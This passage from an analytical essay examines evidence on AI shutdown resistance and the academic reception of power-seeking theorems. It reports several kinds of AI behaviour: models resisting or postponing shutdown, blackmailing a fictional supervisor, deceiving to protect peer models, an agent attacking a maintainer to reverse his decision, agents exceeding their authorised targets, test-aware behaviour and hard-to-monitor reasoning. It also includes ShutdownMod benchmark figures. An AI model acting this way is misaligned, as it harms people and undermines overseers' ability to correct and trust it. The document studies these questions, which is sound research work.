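A commenter on the post compared the test to a maths quiz in which you have been told to let anyone who asks take your pen, so it would be odd to hide it. One of the investigators preferred to compare it to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might reasonably assume that the puzzle is to get round the announcement.

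The result with the replacement warning is evidence against a survival drive strong enough to override clear instructions, if Gemini believed the warning. Compliance after the task was finished is harder to interpret because it fits both explanations. The instructions no longer conflicted, which supports DeepMind's explanation. But an agent that only wants to finish a task also has no reason to stay on afterwards, as LeCun pointed out in 2019, which supports the theorists'.

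One commenter objected that DeepMind had missed the interesting part of the behaviour. On this view, a model can infer that avoiding shutdown would help with its task and still give more weight to an explicit instruction. People can add a line to the prompt to suppress each unwanted subgoal, but they would have to think of every one, and longer training on difficult tasks will probably strengthen the reasoning behind these subgoals.

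Another participant distinguished narrow instrumental convergence, in which a model protects a task it has just been given, from general instrumental convergence, in which training has made the model preserve itself whatever the task. This participant thought narrow convergence and instruction-following explained all the results, and was less worried about models that accept a written rule putting shutdown first.

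The first commenter replied that the distinction matters less than it seems. If a model gets a different goal in each new session, and each time infers that staying on would help, it will keep avoiding shutdown without having any lasting goal. But unlike the optimal agents in the 2021 theorems, the models in these tests gave up their task when the instructions were clear enough.

### Thorstad on the empirical argument

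Thorstad considers both studies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The argument he examines starts from evidence that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. The next step is that some future systems will do so too unless people intervene, and the last is that some will resist when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. He expects critics to accept all but the last step.

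He gives four reasons for doubting that step. Palisade's task involved no significant harm. The evidence came from a single study of a single task. Most of the resistance that persisted under better instructions came from Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. And DeepMind eliminated the resistance in its own tests by giving clearer instructions.

The lack of harm seems the most important of these. A model that keeps solving maths problems against orders may still stop when continuing would hurt someone. The point about Grok 4 is weaker, because most of the thirteen models interfered at least once when nobody had told them to allow shutdown. DeepMind also warned that developers can't be sure their instructions cover every situation. It saw this as a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm.

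### ShutdownMod

The reliance on one task is easier to fix. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, October 2026) turns existing records of agents at work into shutdown tests. Each test cuts a record off partway, inserts a shutdown request and asks a model to respond. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature that shows whether the request came from its trusted operator.

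The researchers used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified, which has software bugs to fix; Terminal-Bench 2, which has command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, which has real conversations between developers and coding agents. Testing seven models with six kinds of request at ten positions in each record made 63,000 tests. The table shows how often each model failed to comply, and how often it stopped when the researchers hid a fake shutdown request in its task data.

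| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Stopped by a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
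| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The models usually stopped. An agent that maximised only its chance of finishing its task would have continued far more often, so being told to stop evidently has a strong effect on these models' behaviour.

Some of the remaining failures involved doubt about whether a request to stop was genuine. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 ignored 23 per cent of requests when it couldn't verify them and none when it could, and it almost never obeyed a fake one. On the same tasks with verification available, 38.6 per cent of all non-compliant responses called the request suspicious, though few of those responses used the check. The off-switch game leaves out this problem because only the human can press the switch. An attacker could switch off a real agent that stops whenever any text tells it to.

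Doubts about authority can't explain all of the non-compliance, because three in five of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the non-compliant responses, the model put the task first. In another 18.5 per cent, it agreed to stop but then chose to postpone, which looks more like confusion about the available actions than resistance.

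Several results suggest that the models were trying to finish their tasks. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a record to 1.2 per cent near the end, where more responses also described the work as nearly done. Kimi treated a request to stop because of a shrinking budget as a reason to hurry, and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In all three sources, non-compliance was lowest when the reason given for stopping was that the team had cancelled the task. A model trying to survive for its own sake would have no obvious reason to accept cancellation more readily than other reasons for stopping.

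These findings fit either goal-directed reasoning or a habit of completing tasks, but a separate result favours habit. Without the signature check, the models failed to comply 502 times on the two benchmarks, and in 77 per cent of those cases they kept working without registering a refusal or delay. This doesn't rule out hidden reasoning, but the responses give no sign that the models were weighing the value of staying on.

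Biyani and colleagues also checked whether the tests looked artificial by having two other language models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.79 for the SWE-chat tests, 0.81 for transcripts from real use, and about 0.95 or higher for the benchmark tests. The low rates on SWE-chat are therefore unlikely to be due only to the tested models recognising a test, assuming they judge transcripts much as the other two models do.

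All the tasks involved software, and the researchers recorded proposed commands without running them. They also tested only what a model does once a request arrives, so a model that manipulated its operator into never making one would get a perfect score.

### Blackmail and loyalty to other models

In another experiment, described by Thorstad, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Lawfare reports that Anthropic ran similar simulations on 16 models from several companies, giving each a harmless goal, such as promoting American manufacturing. Nearly all were willing to blackmail someone or commit other serious misconduct to avoid replacement or shutdown.

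A commenter on DeepMind's analysis pointed out that the models did this even without a specific goal, which makes conflicting instructions look like a poor explanation. General self-preservation would explain the behavior, but so would imitation of thrillers, which often feature a deadline, a secret and a threatened machine.

Models may also protect each other. OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) summarises experiments at two University of California campuses in which models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro used deception to prevent the shutdown of other AI systems, though nobody had told them to. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, describes models defying orders to delete another model. Under the theorems, an agent has a reason to protect another system only if that system is useful for the agent's goal. Unless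 the experiments made the other model useful, imitation or a learned concern for others seems a more likely explanation.

Anthropic (2026) describes an incident outside the laboratory, in which a human maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected a change proposed by an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. The maintainer had not tried to switch the agent off, but its attempt to overturn his decision fits goal-directed behaviour. The agent could also have been copying how people sometimes argue online.

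### System cards in late 2026

AI companies publish system cards, which report safety tests on new models. Some of the most relevant recent figures measure whether agents exceed their authority, which is closer to power-seeking than to resisting shutdown. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0 per cent.

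The more capable model stopped behaving this way, which is evidence that instrumental reasoning does not make such behaviour unavoidable in capable agents. The result suggests that training can greatly reduce the behaviour, at least in situations like the test.

Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, the model worked around safety restrictions or started other agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursuing a goal of its own, and found no long-term strategic deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still low for the next model.

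Newer models make such judgements harder. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 that the model had recognised a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The numbers don't show whether this made the model behave better or worse.

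Models' written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence of why they act as they do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning. DeepMind read a model's reasoning to find out why it resisted shutdown, and that method may work less well on Astra and Mythos 5.1.

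### Tests that would separate the explanations

Experiments that vary what is at stake would tell us more than a model's own account, because each explanation implies that resistance depends on something different.

| Explanation | What resistance should depend on |
|---|---|
| Goal-directed self-preservation | How much of its goal the agent would lose by stopping |
| Conflicting instructions | How clearly people have ranked the instructions |
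| Habits of task completion | How much the situation resembles training tasks that rewarded finishing |
| Imitation | How much the situation resembles a story about a threatened machine |

Suppose an agent gains 1 point for each remaining problem it solves and loses 3 points if it resists shutdown. If it reasons from its goal, it should resist with eight problems left and comply with two left, even if the shutdown notice is identical, whereas an agent acting from habit should behave much the same in both cases. ShutdownMod varied how much of its work the agent had finished, but it didn't control how much the agent would lose by stopping.

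A task that requires an agent to shut down, such as installing an update that needs a restart, would distinguish the instrumental self-preservation described by the theorems from a desire to survive. An agent that values survival only as a means to its goal should shut down willingly, while one that values survival for its own sake should hesitate. An agent imitating a machine that fears shutdown should also hesitate. Researchers could distinguish imitation from a desire to survive by training otherwise identical models with and without stories about machines resisting shutdown.

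Tests could also give the model a goal through training instead of instructions. A commenter suggested this to DeepMind, and one of the investigators expected that training would produce stronger resistance. Biyani and colleagues propose similar tests on models that researchers have deliberately misaligned. They also propose tests in which an agent can influence whether anyone requests a shutdown. Thornley's team has already tried a simple version of these on small models trained to be neutral about when they shut down.

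Clark considers it an open question whether the most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as a bad outcome. If interpretability researchers found such a representation, they could weaken it and test whether the model complied with shutdown more often. If it did, and still performed as well on other tasks, that would be better evidence for goal-directed self-preservation than any explanation the model writes of its own behavior.

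## Did the theorems persuade academics?

A theorem might persuade academics in the sense that reviewers accept the paper, other researchers build on it, sceptics change their minds, or institutions come to rely on it. The theorems on power-seeking and shutdown did well with reviewers, and a fairly small group of researchers has extended or criticised them. There is much less evidence that they changed sceptics' minds.

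### What the reviewers accepted

The main papers on assistance games, the off switch and power-seeking all passed peer review at large AI conferences. NeurIPS also selected the 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues as a spotlight, as it does with a small share of accepted papers.

NeurIPS lists the paper by Turner and colleagues under the keywords "Theory" and "Reinforcement Learning and Planning". A reviewer in those fields can judge whether the theorems follow from the definitions and would interest people who study MDPs. The reviewer doesn't have to decide whether a future AI system will resemble an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues don't ask for that judgement either, and write that they make no claims about when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible. Acceptance is therefore good evidence about the mathematics, but weak evidence that the reviewers started to worry about AI.

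In the abstract of their 2022 follow-up, Turner and Tadepalli warn that some training procedures may eventually produce real-world agents that seek power over people. NeurIPS accepted the paper with that warning in it, which showed that a machine learning conference would publish work on the subject.

### Bolder claims in the early versions

The paper NeurIPS accepted in 2021 claimed less about real AI than its earlier drafts did. The table compares versions from 2020 with the later text.

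| Subject | Versions from 2020 | Text from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | Only those without chance | Chance allowed |
| Discount rates | Only the limits near 0 and near 1 | Every rate, if the symmetries are exact |
| Gathering resources | A theorem that far-sighted optimal agents "will usually acquire resources" | A conjecture |
| Agents in the real world | A theorem "suggests" that most have optimal policies that seek power | No proof that superintelligent agents will seek power |
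| Harm the work might do | None foreseen | It might help someone build agents that disempower people |

As the mathematics became more general, the claims about the world became weaker. In a 2020 version, Turner and colleagues admitted that their results did not apply well to a rich environment if all its states belonged to one large cycle. They still applied the results to most reinforcement learning agents acting in the real world, and ended by asking, "What if we succeed at creating these agents?"

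The abstract also changed. In June 2021, the seventh version said that for most beliefs one might have about an agent's reward function, "one should expect optimal policies to seek power". The published abstract says that "most reward functions make it optimal to seek power". The revision replaced a statement about what to expect with a count of reward functions, leaving readers to decide what to infer from it.

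A later revision of the paper added a footnote saying that the paper assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. This assumption is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward only for winning, and false in others. The footnote appears in the copy on *Turner et al. formal results*, a page on the AI risk reference site Longterm Wiki. By May 2023, Turner was calling his blog post about the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, irrelevant to alignment in practice.

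Someone who read the paper in early 2020 could therefore have believed a claim that its authors no longer made. One influential critic of AI safety arguments apparently did, taking an early version to be a formal statement of the instrumental convergence thesis. Turner said he had since spoken to the critic about the newer results and their limits.

### A warning against using the paper for outreach

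The most direct warning came from a reader who had spent more than 40 hours on the paper and its drafts. Before NeurIPS accepted the paper, the reader commented on a discussion of it that people should probably not use the paper for outreach, even if a major conference accepted it, and should not cite it as formal proof of a core alignment argument. The reader also denied that the paper formalised instrumental convergence, because Bostrom's thesis covers several aims and the reader thought the paper dealt with only one, self-preservation.

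The reader mainly complained that the paper never says in simple terms which environments its headline claim covers, or why those environments matter. The reader counted about 19 non-trivial definitions and gave a one-way street as a counterexample.

Suppose a robot can stop at any of five places in a row, can't turn back, and shuts down at the last one. If all five places have different rewards and the robot maximises its average reward, it should drive on from the first place in four fifths of the possible arrangements of those rewards. But driving on leaves it fewer options. With uniformly distributed rewards and a discount rate near 1, its POWER falls from 5/6 at the first place to 4/5 at the second. So at the first place, most reward functions favour the action that reduces its POWER.

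Turner answered that the theorems still describe this street correctly, because optimal robots tend to end up somewhere other than the last place. That is also right, since shutdown is best in only a fifth of the arrangements. He explained that his result compares two actions only when the long-run outcomes they lead to don't overlap. The street doesn't meet this condition, because a robot that stops at the first place for a while can still reach every later place. He agreed that the paper should have stated the principle.

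The reader also questioned the Pac-Man example. If a ghost moves at random, no policy can be sure of reaching a particular final screen, because the screen shows where the ghosts are. The corollary that Turner and colleagues apply to Pac-Man would then no longer apply, because it needs at least one alternative that the player can reach for certain. The reader asked for an example of an environment where every move involves chance and the main claim still applies.

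The reader also disputed Turner's claim about the vase, pointing out that for every reward function that favours an intact vase, swapping "broken" with "intact" gives one that favours a broken vase, so a robot has no general tendency to preserve it. Turner replied that he had meant only that most optimal robots won't break the vase immediately, and conceded that he had not specified the claim well enough.

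Turner said the advice on outreach had been useful a year earlier, when the paper was very different. He still agreed that nobody should cite it as proof of a core alignment argument, but thought this no longer needed saying. He wrote that "at some point, you're hedging too much," and said he had hedged his claims more carefully than most work he could recall.

A third participant partly agreed with both, saying that the paper lacked a formal description of the environments it covers, but that the class was easy to grasp because it consists of cases where one action leads to more kinds of long-run behaviour than another.

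The warning seems justified for general audiences. Two people who knew the paper very well needed a long exchange to agree on what it implied about a street with five stops, so someone who hears only its title has little chance of getting the conditions right. Longterm Wiki's summary, for example, credits the paper with formalising the idea that intelligent agents would seek resources as well as power, although the published theorems don't include resources.

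### Who built on the results

Much of the later technical work came from people close to the original authors. Tadepalli co-wrote both NeurIPS papers on power-seeking. In the first, Turner and colleagues thank Victoria Krakovna, who later studied trained agents with János Kramár, and Edouard Harris, who extended POWER to settings with several agents. They also thank Ryan Carey and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who were on opposite sides of the argument about the off switch. The follow-up papers are therefore weak evidence of interest from people who did not already work on AI safety, though such overlap is common in a small field and being thanked doesn't mean that someone agrees.

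Several philosophers cite the theorems to limit what people infer from them. Thorstad argues that the theorems don't support a prediction of catastrophe. Tarsney borrows the method of treating rearranged goals as equally likely and reaches a more qualified result. Both add to the paper's citations, so its citation count is a poor measure of how many readers it convinced.

Assistance games spread more widely within machine learning. Researchers have used them to train a building assistant in Minecraft and to decide when a chatbot should ask a question. A researcher can want a more helpful assistant without having a view on shutdown. This probably made the framework easier to adopt, but it also means that using it is poor evidence that a researcher is worried about risk.

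The standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers both assistance games and the off-switch game in its fourth edition (2020). Russell helped invent both, so their inclusion isn't an independent endorsement. It may still matter more in the long run than any conference paper, because students learn that a fixed objective is one option among several rather than the definition of the field.

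### Peer review as a source of authority

Some people who wanted formal papers hoped peer review would make outsiders take the argument seriously. In 2022, a dispute over a paper in *AI Magazine*, a publication of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, tested that hope.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, by Michael Cohen and two co-authors, sets out six assumptions about an advanced agent that plans over the long term in an unfamiliar environment. Cohen argued that, if these hold, the agent would take control of the process that supplies its reward, with catastrophic consequences for people. He then wrote an essay for a prize from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that had invited arguments about the size of the risk from AI. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 35 per cent.

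Cohen told readers that his paper was the only peer-reviewed argument that such a catastrophe is likely. He said "professional computer scientists" had certified it as valid and were obviously not deferring to his community's views.

One reader replied that this appeal to authority made them less inclined to read on. Cohen said he was only giving busy people some quick evidence that the argument was not a shambles. His critic thought that peer review, as a first approximation, certifies only that an author is not an obvious crank and that the argument would interest someone in the field. The critic gave three reasons for doubting that it checks validity:

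- Everyone makes mistakes, reviewers included, yet journals rarely retract papers.
- Checking a computer science paper would often mean checking its code, which authors don't always supply.
- Authors whose paper fails at one journal can send it to another.

Cohen offered to bet on a survey asking computer scientists whether they accept only papers that seem valid. He argued that a low retraction rate might mean that reviewers had already caught the errors. He added that some trust is normal in science and that his claim was about top venues. The critic declined the bet, arguing that what reviewers say about their standards is poor evidence of what they do.

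Another commenter praised the paper and wrote that peer review was a signal in the wider world, though not much of one among people who already argued about AI risk online. The commenter planned to bring up the paper whenever someone in an argument refused to give them the benefit of the doubt.

Even if the reviewers checked every step, they had endorsed only the claim that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and most of the disagreement was about the assumptions. Cohen's first assumption is that an advanced agent will form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person can. A critic accepted that such an agent could work out where its reward comes from, but disputed that it would therefore pursue reward. A monk, for example, may realise that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because taking it would change what he cares about.

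Cohen replied that one can predict much of what an agent will do without knowing its deeper motives. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, he would probably end up in prison, whatever his reasons. This argument works once we know what the agent is trying to do, but the monk example is about whether it would try at all. The same critic also couldn't see how catastrophe followed from the six assumptions alone, even granting that the agent would interfere with its reward.

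The figure of 35 per cent depended on further judgements. Cohen listed ways humanity might survive, gave each a probability he considered optimistic, and added them up. He allowed 20 per cent for governments successfully banning dangerous agents, and another 28 per cent for some group stopping everyone else from deploying one. These numbers came from his essay, so the review of the *AI Magazine* paper did not cover them.

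Reviewers can confirm the power-seeking theorems, which show that optimal policies tend to keep options open in certain environments. But the theorems don't give a probability of disaster, and anyone who wants one has to add estimates that no conference reviewer has checked.

### Whether sceptics changed their minds

If the theorems had changed many minds, AI researchers should at least have heard of instrumental convergence, the idea the theorems formalise. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and only 21 per cent had heard of it. Yet 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so more than half of the sample must have shared that concern without having heard the term. Some may have met the idea under another name, but few can have been persuaded by papers that use the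 term throughout.

Surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, come closer to measuring the argument's appeal. The group showed researchers who had published at major machine learning conferences a passage in which Russell argues, among other things, that a capable system will want to keep existing and acquire resources to succeed at its task. It then asked them whether the argument pointed to an important problem. In 2016, 39 per cent chose one of the two strongest of five answers, "very important" or "among the most important problems in the field". The figure was 58 per cent in 2022 and 54 per cent in 2023.

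Most of the work on assistance games, the off switch and optimal policies appeared between the first two surveys, so it may have helped persuade academics. But language models improved enormously in the same six years, and the passage that respondents read gave the informal argument without any theorem. The respondents also differed between surveys.

Some well-known researchers have attributed their change of mind to expecting very capable AI sooner. Geoffrey Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. Yoshua Bengio also shortened his estimate after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The theorems don't address timing, since they hold for an optimal agent regardless of when, or whether, one is built.

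The theorems could still have contributed indirectly. A researcher who thinks superhuman AI is fifty years away has little reason to study what goals it would have. If new systems convince that researcher it will arrive sooner, an argument published years earlier may seem worth reading. The argument would then have shaped a change of mind that the new systems prompted, and the researcher might not be able to say how much each contributed.

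The people who argued on Facebook in 2019 have shown little public sign that the theorems changed their minds. At a debate in Toronto in June 2023, well over a year after the power-seeking theorems were published, Bengio argued that AI research poses an existential threat, while Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. LeCun had accepted Russell's calculation in 2019 but objected to its premises, so a more general calculation gave him no new reason to change his mind. Mitchell doubts that a generally intelligent machine could have a goal separate from its common sense, and the theorems assume that separation.

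Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from these histories. They could randomly assign participants to read the informal argument, the theorem with its assumptions, or an account of recent AI progress, then compare how far each group's views shifted. Those who read the theorem might even become less worried, since a clear list of assumptions gives sceptics something specific to reject.

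### Funders, companies and the argument from first principles

Institutions supported work on the theorems before anyone could have relied on the results. Turner and colleagues thank the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which already took risks from advanced AI seriously. Their funding therefore shows that concern about AI led to the theorems, rather than the reverse. Turner and colleagues also thank the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds basic research, for supporting Tadepalli.

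AI companies have more direct influence than academics over how people build AI systems. In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei took the risk of AI seeking power seriously but rejected the usual argument for it. He wrote that pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often clean-sounding stories are wrong, and how hard it is to predict from first principles what a model will do across millions of environments.

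Amodei thinks the argument rests on a hidden assumption that AI models single-mindedly pursue one coherent, narrow goal. He wrote that Anthropic's research has found them to be much more psychologically complex. He offered a version of the concern that doesn't depend on this assumption, and called it more moderate and more robust.

The theorems address only part of Amodei's criticism. Turner and colleagues stated their assumptions openly, which Amodei says the pessimists fail to do. But one of those assumptions is that the agent maximises a single reward function, which is close to the picture he rejects. The proofs can't justify this assumption because they start from it.

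One critic of the essay responded that the value of power is a fact about the world rather than about any particular AI, and that it helps to explain markets, games and computer security. The critic argued that current models don't seek power only because they are not yet very capable, and that a system that never comes to seek power will not be capable enough for the most ambitious tasks. Even if developers built a system that could do those tasks without seeking power, the critic added, somebody else could build a more capable one that did seek it.

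A defender of Amodei distinguished an agent that searches for whatever would make its goal most likely from one that training has shaped to do a job. A coding agent of the first kind would work out how to maximise the chance that the software gets written, and would find that taking over the world is one way. The second kind can follow that reasoning and still just write the code, because nothing in its training inclined it to act on the conclusion. The defender admitted that people do both. Reaching the Moon requires working backwards from a goal, but experts in most established fields rely on trained judgement, and do better than novices who try to reason everything out.

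Another participant asked what the evidence was. Economists find it useful to model people as maximising utility, but this participant said that doesn't show every intelligent system does so, and wanted someone to measure how well each theory matches reality.

The tests on language models favour the defender for present systems, since most models stop working when a legitimate operator clearly tells them to. Amodei's critic would expect that result from systems that are still weak, so it doesn't settle their dispute. Only evidence from more capable agents, with more to gain from ignoring the order, could settle it.
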